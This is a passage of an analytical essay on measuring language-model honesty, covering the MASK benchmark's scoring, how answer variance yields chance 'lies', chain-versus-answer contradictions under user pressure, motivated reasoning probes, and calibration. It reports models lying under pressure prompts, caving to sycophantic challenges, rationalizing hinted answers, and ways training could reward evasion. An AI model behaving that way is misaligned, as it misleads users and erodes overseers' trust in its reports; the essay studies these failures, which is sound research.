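Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned the definition into a test with 1,500 items, 1,000 of them public. They count a statement as a lie if it differs from the model's belief and the model intends someone to accept it as true. They wrote situations in which a false answer could plausibly mislead somebody, rather than checking the intent behind each answer.

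Each item concerns a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test works as follows for a typical yes/no item.

1. The model answers a pressure prompt once. In an item that Inspect Evals' *MASK* reproduces, the prompt makes the model a communications officer who must protect a man's image "by any means necessary". A user then asks whether he is guilty of voter fraud.
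2. In separate conversations, with no role to play, the model answers a neutral version of the question three times.
3. If those three answers agree, the model answers two related questions once each. In this item, one asks for its thoughts on the case and the other suggests that the accusations are just political attacks.
4. Another language model, acting as a judge, works out what each reply implies about the original claim. A program then compares the pressured statement with the neutral belief.

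If the three neutral answers differ, or a related answer contradicts them, the model counts as having "no belief" on that item. Numerical items omit the two related questions. By default, the version in Inspect Evals, a collection of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, ignores related answers that take no position and rejects the belief only if a related answer contradicts it. For 274 of the public items, the prompt supplies the facts, so the test treats them as known to the model and includes no belief questions.

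The honesty score is 1 minus the share of items on which the model lied. Evasive answers and items on which the model had no belief count as not lying. In the original results, GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of items and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 42.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% and was openly honest on 47.6%, the highest share of any model. Models trained with more computing power tended to be correct about more of the facts (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to have lower honesty scores (−0.60).

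The scoring rule explains some of this pattern. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, had the lowest lie rate, at 13.1%, but it was openly honest on only 13.9% of items. On the other 73%, it was evasive or had no belief. A model that gave random answers to every neutral question would rarely pass the consistency check, so it would also have a low lie rate.

Ren and colleagues therefore left out the items on which a model had no belief. The negative correlation with computing power weakened but did not disappear. A reader proposed dropping evasions as well, so that the score would compare only honest answers with lies. By that measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would score 64% (47.6 / 74.2) and GPT-4o 33%. A co-author replied that both kinds of score were valid, but that it might be unfair to compare models after removing different items for each. The co-author also wanted to keep evasions because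 a model that always evades tells no outright lies.

Leaving out the items on which a model has no belief can noticeably change its honesty score. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a reasoning model an honesty score of 62.7% and a normalised score of 55.5%. If normalising means leaving out those items, as it does in MASK, the model had no belief on about 16% of all items (1 − 37.3 / 44.5).

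Some recent models score far higher than those in the original study. The best result on Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard with 500 private items, is 96.28%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists scores of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and more often went along with system prompts that asked it to assert claims it knew to be false. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* describes a similar divide across seven new models. Two were much more honest than the old trend would predict, while most of the others still followed it.

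Small differences between high scores mean little. Human labels on 150 items matched the automated judges' verdicts 86.4% of the time. A model that scores 96% is judged to lie on only 4% of items, so a modest number of judging errors could account for much of its lie rate.

### Whose belief the test measures

The pressured statement always comes from a different run than the neutral answers used to infer the model's belief. On the single-run view, this is like asking five people what they think and then calling a sixth a liar because he disagrees with them. The neutral answers are good evidence about the pressured run only if the model would reach the same conclusion nearly every time.

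That assumption is usually safe for well-known facts. The test also suits the distribution view and the prior-disposition view better, since both attribute the belief to something the runs share. The answers to the three repeated questions are a small sample from the answer distribution. The "no belief" category fits a model whose answers vary too much for us to attribute an outright belief to it.

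In another of the paper's checks, the experimenters let GPT-4o answer under pressure, then removed the pressure and asked it in the same conversation whether the answer had been honest. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's label in 83.6% of the cases classed as honest or lying. This is good evidence that most of the labels mark real conflicts between what the model said and what it believed. It isn't conclusive, because a model may change its opinion when asked whether it was honest, or may stay in its role.

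### Lies that chance would produce

Now suppose that pressure has no effect at all. The model answers "yes" in 70% of runs and "no" in 30%, whatever the prompt. The three neutral runs agree with probability

0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.343 + 0.027 = 0.37

In these cases the model passes the first check. A fresh run then contradicts the agreed answer with probability

(0.343 × 0.3 + 0.027 × 0.7) / 0.37 = 0.33

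So if the test had only the three repeated questions, the model would appear to lie about 12% of the time (0.37 × 0.33), simply because its answers vary.

The two related questions on yes/no items reduce this number. If their answers also split 70/30 and are independent, all five agree only 17% of the time, and about 5% of such items count as chance lies. The table gives the same calculation for other splits.

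| Split between runs | Chance lies with three neutral answers | Chance lies with five | Contradictions among items that pass all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 50% |
| 70/30 | 12.2% | 5.2% | 31% |
| 95/5 | 4.3% | 3.9% | 5% |
| 99/1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1% |

Asking more neutral questions removes items from the test but barely changes what happens on the items that remain. A model that answers "yes" on 70% of runs and "no" on the rest still has a 30% chance of answering "no" on its next run, however many times in a row it has answered "yes".

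Chance can't explain the high lie rates of the older models. On these assumptions, with five neutral answers, chance produces lies on at most 6.7% of items, however the runs split. The items also concern verifiable facts, on which a capable model's runs rarely disagree. But chance matters more as models improve. If a model gave the less common answer in 1% of runs, chance lies would make up about a quarter of the 3.7% lie rate behind the leaderboard's top score.

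Chance also inflates a stricter measure that Ren and colleagues tried, which repeats the pressure prompt ten times and counts the item as a lie if the model lies even once. Under this measure, GPT-4o's lie rate rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. If the single-run rate is typical, GPT-4o lied in some runs but not others on at least 18.5% of items. Part of that variation may come from changes in whether the model chooses to lie, and part from changes in what it takes the facts to be. A model that answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, and that answered "yes" in the check, would have a 97% chance of contradicting that answer at least once in ten runs (1 − 0.7¹⁰), even if pressure had no effect.

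A simple control would separate the effect of pressure from ordinary variation between runs. After the belief questions, the experimenters could ask the neutral question once more and score the answer as if it had been given under pressure. Any answers scored as lies in this control would reflect ordinary variation, so the effect of pressure would be the increase over that rate when the model is pressured.

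### Three cases

Suppose that X is the answer a model usually gives. The views then differ over three kinds of run that might count as lying.

| Case | Single-run view | Distribution view | Prior-disposition view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chain concludes X, but the answer says not-X | A slip, or a lie if the run means to deceive | Conflicts with the belief if most runs conclude X | Conflicts with the belief if the model already held X |
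| Under pressure, the chain argues its way to not-X and says so | Sincere, though perhaps badly reasoned | Conflicts with the neutral runs but may agree with most pressured ones | Conflicts with the belief if an earlier belief in X survives |
| A minority run concludes not-X without any pressure | Sincere | Conflicts with the majority, but without a motive | A slip, or no earlier belief to conflict with |

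### When the answer contradicts the chain

In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) found many runs of the first kind. They asked a model a question, then challenged its answer in eight more rounds with expressions of doubt, appeals to experts and wrong suggestions, but no new evidence. A judge model read each chain without seeing the question and recorded which answer the chain reached.

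In one example, a user asked Qwen3-32B where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. After the user followed up with "Are you sure?", the model worked through the options again in its chain of thought and concluded that the answer was C, but its reply to the user gave D.

Li and colleagues looked at the first round in which a model abandoned a correct answer. With Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode on, its chain of thought still reached the correct answer in 50.7% of those cases on general-knowledge questions and 50.0% on a harder set. With the reasoning mode off, so that any working had to appear in the reply, the figures were 12.8% and 14.6%. They conclude that reasoning creates the gap between the chain of thought and the answer.

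The counts suggest a less dramatic interpretation. On the general-knowledge questions, the model gave way 67 times with reasoning and 179 times without. The chain had the right answer in about 34 of the 67 cases and 23 of the 179. Reasoning made these contradictions between chain and answer somewhat more common, but its larger effect was to reduce the cases in which both were wrong from about 156 to 33.

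The effect is also smaller where the answer is the last step of the working. On arithmetic problems, the chain was still right in 32% of first reversals, though there were only 25. GPT-OSS-20B, which writes its chain in a separate channel as Qwen3-32B does, had a rate of 52.9% on the harder questions, but from only 17 reversals. The judge's readings seem accurate. GPT-4o checked 100 of the contradictory chains and named the same answer in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed in one.

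The model probably had the correct answer available in most of these runs. Just before Qwen3-32B wrote its answer letter, the correct letter was the most probable one in 84% of the contradictory cases, with an average probability of 0.82. The researchers infer that something later overrode the correct answer, and note that the errors were concentrated where the user had named a particular wrong option. Random sampling could also explain some of the errors. If the software drew the letter from that distribution, it would pick a wrong one 18% of the time, and the experimenters had selected only cases where the answer was wrong.

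If the model's neutral runs also favour C, all three views can agree that it believed C in the tonsil example. Whether it lied then depends on intent. Its chain contained no plan to mislead anyone and ended with the answer the model had found. This looks more like working out a sum correctly and writing the wrong figure in the box than like lying. Li and colleagues say that the unclear chains fit a partial separation of chain and answer better than a model that "knows and lies".

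A chain can supply the missing intent. Suppose the model, as the communications officer, concluded in its chain that the man was guilty and that admitting it would damage his image, and then denied his guilt. The belief, the motive and the false statement would all belong to one run, so the single-run view would count the denial as a lie, which is the natural verdict.

Under the distribution view, a run that tries to deceive the user may not count as lying. Suppose 70 of 100 neutral runs end in "yes", but one run concludes "no" and decides to say "yes" because the user would prefer it. Its statement matches the belief the distribution view attributes to the model, even though the run meant to mislead the user about its own conclusion. This is a strong reason not to use the answer distribution to decide whether a particular run lied.

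### When the chain changes its mind

Pressure can also change a model's reasoning, so that the reasoning ends up supporting the answer the model gives. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) classified why models abandoned correct answers when users challenged them. Half of the cases involved self-doubt after simple questioning or deference to authority or consensus. In 44% of Grok-4.1's failures, the model adopted a specific wrong answer suggested by the user and argued for it.

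In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied this as "motivated reasoning". They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's opinion or an answer already written into the conversation. They labelled a response "motivated" if the model gave the hinted answer only when it saw the hint, and "aligned" if it gave that answer both times. They used greedy decoding, so random variation between runs could not produce the labels.

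They then excluded the chains that mentioned the hint and trained probes on the model's activations in the rest. The probes could distinguish motivated responses from all others before the model had written any reasoning, with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.82. A probe at the end of the chain was better than GPT-5-nano at distinguishing motivated responses from aligned ones, even though GPT-5-nano could read the whole chain.

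Another probe was used to identify which option the hint had favoured. For Qwen3-8B on one set of questions, its accuracy was 99% at the start of the chain, fell to nearly 25% (the rate for guessing) in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. The model seems to have returned to the hint as it neared its answer, even though the chain never mentioned the hint.

The probes detect the hint, or the likelihood that it will change the model's answer. They don't show that the model still believes its original answer when it gives the new one, so they don't establish that it knew the right answer and hid it. Similarly, a juror won over by a charismatic lawyer may have reasoned badly and may be wrong about what persuaded her, but she isn't lying when she says that the defendant is innocent.

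The hint may also give the model a reason to change its mind. An unsure model should usually give some weight to an answer that an expert recommends. Ren and colleagues left prompts with supposed new evidence out of MASK because such prompts could change the model's belief as well as its statement.

How firmly the model held its first answer also matters. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) compared puzzles that models usually solved with ones they usually didn't, with reasoning switched off. When the user challenged a correct answer, the model gave way in 9 of 301 conversations (3.0%) on the puzzles it usually solved and in 27 of 70 (38.6%) on the others. Many of the correct answers in the second group were probably lucky guesses, and a model that abandons a lucky guess has little belief to contradict.

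If a model reasons its way to not-X during a run and then states not-X, the statement is sincere on the single-run view. On the prior-disposition view, it may be insincere if the model's earlier belief in X persists and still guides its behavior. The case for calling the statement a lie is much stronger if the model then makes a decision that only makes sense if X is true.

Reading the chain more closely may not settle the matter. Jeripity Venkata's *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning that models wrote when they accepted a false document with the reasoning they wrote when they rejected it. In 71 such pairs, the two chains were almost as similar as chains that led to the same answer (0.784 against 0.817, where unrelated chains scored 0.140). In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the same man in both chains as an astronomer, a comet discoverer and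 a guitar teacher. It then accepted a document that called him a politician in one case and rejected the document in the other. The two prompts gave different instructions and the sample was small, but the example shows that two chains can present the same facts without revealing why the model accepted a claim in one and rejected it in the other.

### When a minority run simply disagrees

Suppose 70% of runs end in "yes", and one run ends in "no" without any pressure on the model. This is the easiest case to judge. The model has no apparent motive to deceive, and its answer agrees with its reasoning in that run. If the user is misled, the cause is error or bad luck.

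The run may be a slip, as the prior-disposition view allows, but a slip is not a lie. If the model is in between believing and not believing, it has no definite belief for the run to contradict. A benchmark that compared this run with three others that agreed with each other could still label it a lie, so it matters how often runs would be labelled lies by chance.

### When pressure changes the rate

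Suppose the share of runs ending in "yes" falls from 70% without pressure to 20% with it. With enough runs, this would be overwhelming evidence that pressure changed the model's answers. But 30% of runs ended in "no" even without pressure, so the drop alone can't show which of the 80% now ending in "no" did so because of the pressure.

One can still put bounds on the number. Imagine pairing each pressured run with a run that had no pressure. At least 50 of 100 pairs must have gone from "yes" to "no", since the share of "yes" fell by 50 points. At most 70 can have done so, because only 70 started at "yes". So between 62.5% and 87.5% of the "no" answers under pressure (50 / 80 and 70 / 80) would have been "yes" without it. (The pairing is only a device, since there is no fact about which unpressured run a pressured one "would have been".)

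Those percentages don't measure how often the model lied, however. Pressure may have led the model to conclude "yes" but answer "no" in some runs, and to reason its way to a sincere "no" in others. Both would shift the distribution of answers in the same way.

Real results have the same limitation. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that false pressure lowered the accuracy of all six models it tested. The reasoning model o3 fell from 73.5% to 66.5%. The drop is a fair measure of harm, but o3 was already wrong on more than a quarter of the questions before any pressure, so we can't tell from the two averages whether the pressure caused a particular wrong answer, let alone whether that answer was a lie.

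### Blame, evaluation and training

Blame applies to particular acts, so a charge of lying requires evidence about the run that made the statement, and the single-run view suits this purpose best. The strongest evidence would be a chain of thought that reaches one conclusion and plans to state another, or a run that answers "no" while otherwise acting as if the answer were yes. If anything deserves the charge, it may be the instance rather than the model. A company can be at fault for deploying a model when it knows that pressure moves the model's answers from 70% to 20%, even if no single run lied.

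Someone evaluating two models to choose between them wants to know how often each will give a false answer when a customer or employer pushes for one. The change in the answer distribution under pressure measures this directly, and it includes cases where the model was persuaded or lied. An evaluator could separately report that change, the rate of contradictions between chain and answer, and the share of neutral runs that disagree with each other. A single "honesty" percentage combines these and also gives a higher score to a model with no stable opinion.

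Training needs the most care, because a model will adapt to whatever the score rewards. If developers penalised every statement that differed from the majority of neutral runs, they would punish sincere conclusions that the model reaches in only a minority of runs. They would also reward the model for giving the same answer every time, whether or not its evidence justified that answer. If they used the MASK rule unchanged, a model could improve its score by becoming evasive or by answering neutral questions inconsistently.

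Penalising contradictions within a run seems a better target, but it isn't straightforward either. Li and colleagues tried the simplest repair, without any training. Whenever the chain and the answer disagreed, they had the model rewrite its answer to match the chain's conclusion. On the general-knowledge questions, this corrected 13% of the cases and harmed 56%, because chains written under pressure also contained the user's wrong suggestion. If training rewarded agreement, a model could also earn the reward by writing chains that argue for whatever it was going to say, which would turn visible contradictions into motivated reasoning.

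## What one run can honestly say about its confidence

In the invented example, a run can end with "no, 90% sure" even though 70% of runs from the same prompt end in "yes". That answer is not a lie if nothing in the run aims to mislead the user. But a speaker can be less than honest without lying, for instance by sounding surer than she is.

On the single-run view, the statement is sincere if the run would also bet and act as though "no" were 90% likely, though 90% may be far too high. On the distribution view, the run misreports the model's credence in "no", which is 0.30. On the prior-disposition view, the model began with a credence of 0.45 in "no", so the run presents a nearly even judgement as a confident one.

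### Matching the wording to the spread of answers

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to score such statements. For each claim in an answer, they compare two numbers between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the claim, judging only by how the answer words it. Confidence is 1 minus the share of resampled answers that contradict the claim. The score is:

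faithfulness = 1 − the average, over the claims in the answer, of |decisiveness − confidence|

They drew 20 further answers to each question and had another language model judge both the wording and the contradictions. In the example, about 14 of the 20 further runs would contradict "no", so the confidence in "no" is 0.30. The decisiveness of "no, 90% sure" is 0.90, and its faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between the two, or 0.40. A run that answers "yes, 90% sure" scores 0.80. To score 1, the "no" run would have to give its answer a 30% chance of being right, which implies that the answer is probably yes.

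Anyone who uses this score as a test of honesty has already adopted the distribution view, because the formula equates the model's real confidence with the agreement between its answers. Yona and colleagues allow other estimates of confidence. If we use the forced answer before reasoning, which gives "no" a probability of 0.45, the same statement scores 0.55. If we use a forced answer at the end of the run, which would give "no" a probability of nearly 1, it scores about 0.90.

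The cMFG score compares models by averaging their faithfulness evenly over all levels of confidence. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, the models tested, which are now old, scored between 0.52 and 0.57. The best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra with an instruction to hedge when unsure. Even with that instruction, the models often hedged answers they gave consistently and sounded sure of answers that varied. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts current leading models at 0.5 to 0.7.

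These scores are worse than they look. A model that expressed 50% confidence in every answer would score 0.75, because the average distance between 0.5 and a number spread evenly from 0 to 1 is 0.25. It would outscore all of these models, even though its stated confidence would never change with its actual confidence.

In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to each step of a chain of thought. They estimated confidence from the model's activations, from its token probabilities, and by resampling each step ten times from the same preceding text. The estimates disagreed about the same chains. Across chains, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the estimate from token probabilities but only 0.10 with the one from resampling. Prompts that had helped ordinary models express their confidence more faithfully made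 almost no difference to reasoning models.

Training on another model's reasoning chains made two small models less faithful. On graduate-level questions, Qwen2.5-7B wrote more hesitation and self-correction, and its decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, but the confidence estimated from its activations stayed at about 0.92. On questions this hard, the hesitation might still match the model's accuracy, but faithfulness does not measure that match.

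The resampling in this study also differs from counting whole runs because it tests whether a model would write a similar next step, given what it has written so far. A chain could be stable at every step after an early fork and still end in an answer that most runs don't reach.

### Whether a run can know what other runs would say

A run has no access to the other runs, but its activations may contain information about where else the reasoning could have gone. Zur and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model prompted to think step by step, on ten algebra word problems. At each token of a chain, they estimated the continuation distribution, o_t, by sampling, then trained a probe to predict it from the activations at that token.

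They measured the error by KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and grows as the predicted distribution departs from the real one. Predicting equal chances for every answer gave an error of 1.53, while the probe's error was 0.11. A probe on the activations of a different model, Gemma 2 2B, given the same text, had an error of 0.19. Most of the information the probe used was therefore available from the text of the chain. Llama's own activations added something, though part of the gap may be due to Gemma's smaller size. The test positions also seem to have come from the same chains as the training positions, which would make prediction easier because o_t can stay flat for long stretches.

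Even with perfect access to o_t, a run that is about to answer "no" could not warn the user about the 70/30 split, because by then o_t gives "yes" a probability of about 0. To give that warning, the run would need o_0. The activations on the prompt might contain some trace of o_0, but the run would also have to be able to report that trace.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, asked models for something close to o_0. They gave each model difficult ethical dilemmas with two options, and used ten runs with reasoning to estimate how often it chose each one. Then, without letting the model reason, they asked it to predict which option it would eventually choose, and separately asked it to answer the dilemma. For GPT-5.2, the predictions were much closer to those estimated frequencies than the immediate answers were. They conclude that the model has access to how it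 would behave after reasoning.

The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because KL divergence penalizes overconfidence heavily. Suppose the real split is 70/30. An immediate answer that gives the first option 99% has an error of 0.78, while a prediction of 50/50 has an error of 0.08. A prompt that only made the model less certain would therefore reduce the error, which could be mistaken for self-knowledge. Their analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, partly supports this concern, since asking for a prediction made the model spread its attention more widely over the dilemma.

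Their comparisons between models are better evidence. Over four tasks, including the dilemmas, models tended to predict their own behaviour better than other models predicted it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found almost no such advantage on nine tests of behaviour such as giving in to pressure, lying and misusing tools. It asked models how often they would behave in a certain way under different conditions, then compared their predictions with measured rates. When models saw the exact test questions, the average correlation between their self-predictions and the measured rates was 0.24. It was 0.28 when the same models predicted the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 when the predictions came from what other models had said about themselves. Results for three frontier models, with and without reasoning, followed the same pattern.

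The studies covered different questions, so both could be right. A model might have some access to its next answer but little to its habits across many situations. The second study suggests how a run could give a sensible probability of being right without introspection. Models largely agree on which subjects are hard, so the run could rely on recognising a question that models tend to get wrong.

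In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could describe its range of answers in a single output, such as "most likely Paris, but possibly Marseille". They hid words in fresh answers from the model and had another model guess them, once after reading the description and once after reading 50 sampled answers. A good description should lead to the same guesses as the samples, so a lower score, meaning a smaller difference, is better.

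| Reasoning model | One plain answer | Description after reasoning | Description of ten sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 96 | 105 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 2.5 32B | 96 | 108 | 91 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93 | 96 | 86 |
| Qwen3 8B | 103 | 104 | 90 |

All four models described their answers well enough once they had sampled and read ten of them. Without the samples, reasoning about the possibilities did worse than giving one answer. A possible reason is that the models listed answers someone might give rather than answers they would give themselves. Qwen2.5 72B, a larger ordinary model, did this on 36% of questions, where its reasoned description offered several possibilities although its sampled answers all agreed.

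### Calibration

Calibration is a different standard for confidence, which compares a model's answers with the truth rather than with its other runs. A model's stated confidence is calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it says 90%, 60% of the time when it says 60%, and so on. Calibration is a property of a set of statements, so one run's "90% sure" can't be calibrated or miscalibrated by itself.

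A split between runs still limits how many of them can be right. If they split 70/30 and each claims 90% confidence, they are overconfident on average, because at most 70% of them can be right. The model could only be calibrated overall if it also claimed 90% confidence on other questions that more than 90% of its runs got right.

Studies seem to disagree on whether reasoning improves calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models are better calibrated than ordinary ones, and that their calibration improves as the chain of thought unfolds. The gain seems to come from slow, exploratory reasoning, since ordinary models also improved after seeing three examples of it. But *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding only correct answers left a 7-billion-parameter model badly overconfident.

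Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model's calibration error was 0.37 and its accuracy was 63%. A model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would have the same error at that accuracy. The tested model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its outputs averaged only 92 tokens, so it had little slow thinking to help it.

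Damani and colleagues then changed the reward. The model had to state a confidence q with each answer, and received:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 90% earns 0.70 − (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81) = 0.45 on average, while stating 70% earns 0.49, the maximum for that answer. In general, an answer with probability p of being right earns at most p² on average. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability, and it gains nothing by choosing a bad answer and admitting that it is bad.

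With this reward, the gap fell from 0.37 to 0.03, and accuracy hardly changed (62.1%). On six sets of questions from outside the training data, the gap fell by more than half, from 0.46 to 0.21, but was still large. Asking the original model to analyse its uncertainty, without changing the reward, only reduced the gap on the training task to 0.34. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this kind of training to the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as in its answer.

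Damani and colleagues also checked whether confidence in competing answers was consistent across runs. For each distinct answer, they averaged the confidence of the runs that gave it, then added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should be at most 1. In the invented example, the total is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. After the new training, totals were close to 1 on the training task but still above 1 on other questions.

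### When the truth and the spread require different numbers

The confidence a run should state to be calibrated can differ from the confidence that reflects the spread of answers across runs. Suppose a model faces many yes/no questions, and on each of them 70% of its runs give one answer and 30% give the other. Suppose also that the majority answer is right on 90% of the questions.

| What the run can tell about its answer | Confidence that matches the truth | Confidence that matches the spread |
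|---|---|---|
| It is the majority answer | 90% | 70% |
| It is the minority answer | 10% | 30% |
| It can't tell which | 66% | 58% |

In the last row, a run's chance of being right is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and the chance that another run would agree with it is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A run that has no information about whether it is typical should report 66% confidence to be calibrated, whether it ends in "yes" or "no". The confidences in the two answers then add up to 1.32, which fails the test of consistency across runs. On the single-run view this is not a fault, because each run has reasoned differently and its confidence reasonably reflects its own reasoning. A run could be expected to do better only if it had some access to the other runs.

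The difference is largest when every run makes the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looked for such cases among the science questions in GPQA. With GPT-4.1, an older model that is not trained to reason at length, 28% of the distinct cases were confidently wrong for everyone who ran them. A run that answered "C, certain" on one of these would accurately report the spread of answers across runs, but its answer would be wrong. When the options were shuffled, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content in only 56% of cases, so part of its apparent confidence was a preference for a particular letter.

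### What an honest answer should include

Under the least demanding norm, a run only has to state its conclusion. People say "the shop is shut" without adding a percentage, and on the single-run view a plain "no" reports exactly what the run believes. But readers take a plain answer as a confident one, so someone who hears "no" from a run that considers it 60% likely is misled about the run's confidence. A run could avoid this by making a vaguer claim that it is surer of, such as naming a decade instead of a year. Yona and colleagues tried asking for this, but cMFG stayed between 0.51 and 0.54.

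Under a stronger norm, the model gives its conclusion with a calibrated probability, which is more useful to someone who has to act. If a user should order a medical test whenever the chance of disease exceeds 20%, she should not order it when the model answers "no, 90% sure", but she should when it answers "no, 66% sure". Developers can also check these probabilities against the facts without first settling what the model believes, and can train the model to improve them.

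Calibration isn't the same as honesty, though. A person who sincerely says 90% and is right two times in three is overconfident, not dishonest. A model that gave 66% after every answer could be perfectly calibrated, but the user would learn nothing about any particular answer. To count as an honest report, the number should also match how the run behaves. There is some evidence for this in the most capable models, where Smolin and Wilder found that one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the responses together. But as Keeling and Street point out, a single report is a random draw, and calibration learned on one kind of question carries over only partly to others.

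The most demanding norm also requires a warning that another run might answer differently. Users have good reason to want this warning, because someone who sees only one run has no other way to learn that answers vary. A patient would likewise expect her doctor to mention that most of his colleagues disagree with him. On the distribution view, omitting the warning conceals most of what the model believes.

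Unlike a doctor who has spoken to his colleagues, a run that has seen only its own chain would usually be guessing whether other runs would answer differently, and the results from Kirchhof and colleagues suggest that it would often guess badly. If developers rewarded warnings that an answer might vary, models would probably learn to attach them even to answers that never vary, and users would learn to ignore them. It seems unfair to call a run dishonest for omitting something it has no reliable way to know. The obligation falls more naturally on the company that runs the model, because it can sample more answers before replying.

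In the experiments with reasoning models, sampling ten answers and describing them took about twice as long as producing one description. If a model's answers to a question split 70/30, ten runs would show some disagreement 97% of the time, but with a 95/5 split, all ten would agree 60% of the time. A product that finds no disagreement should therefore tell the user how many runs it compared.
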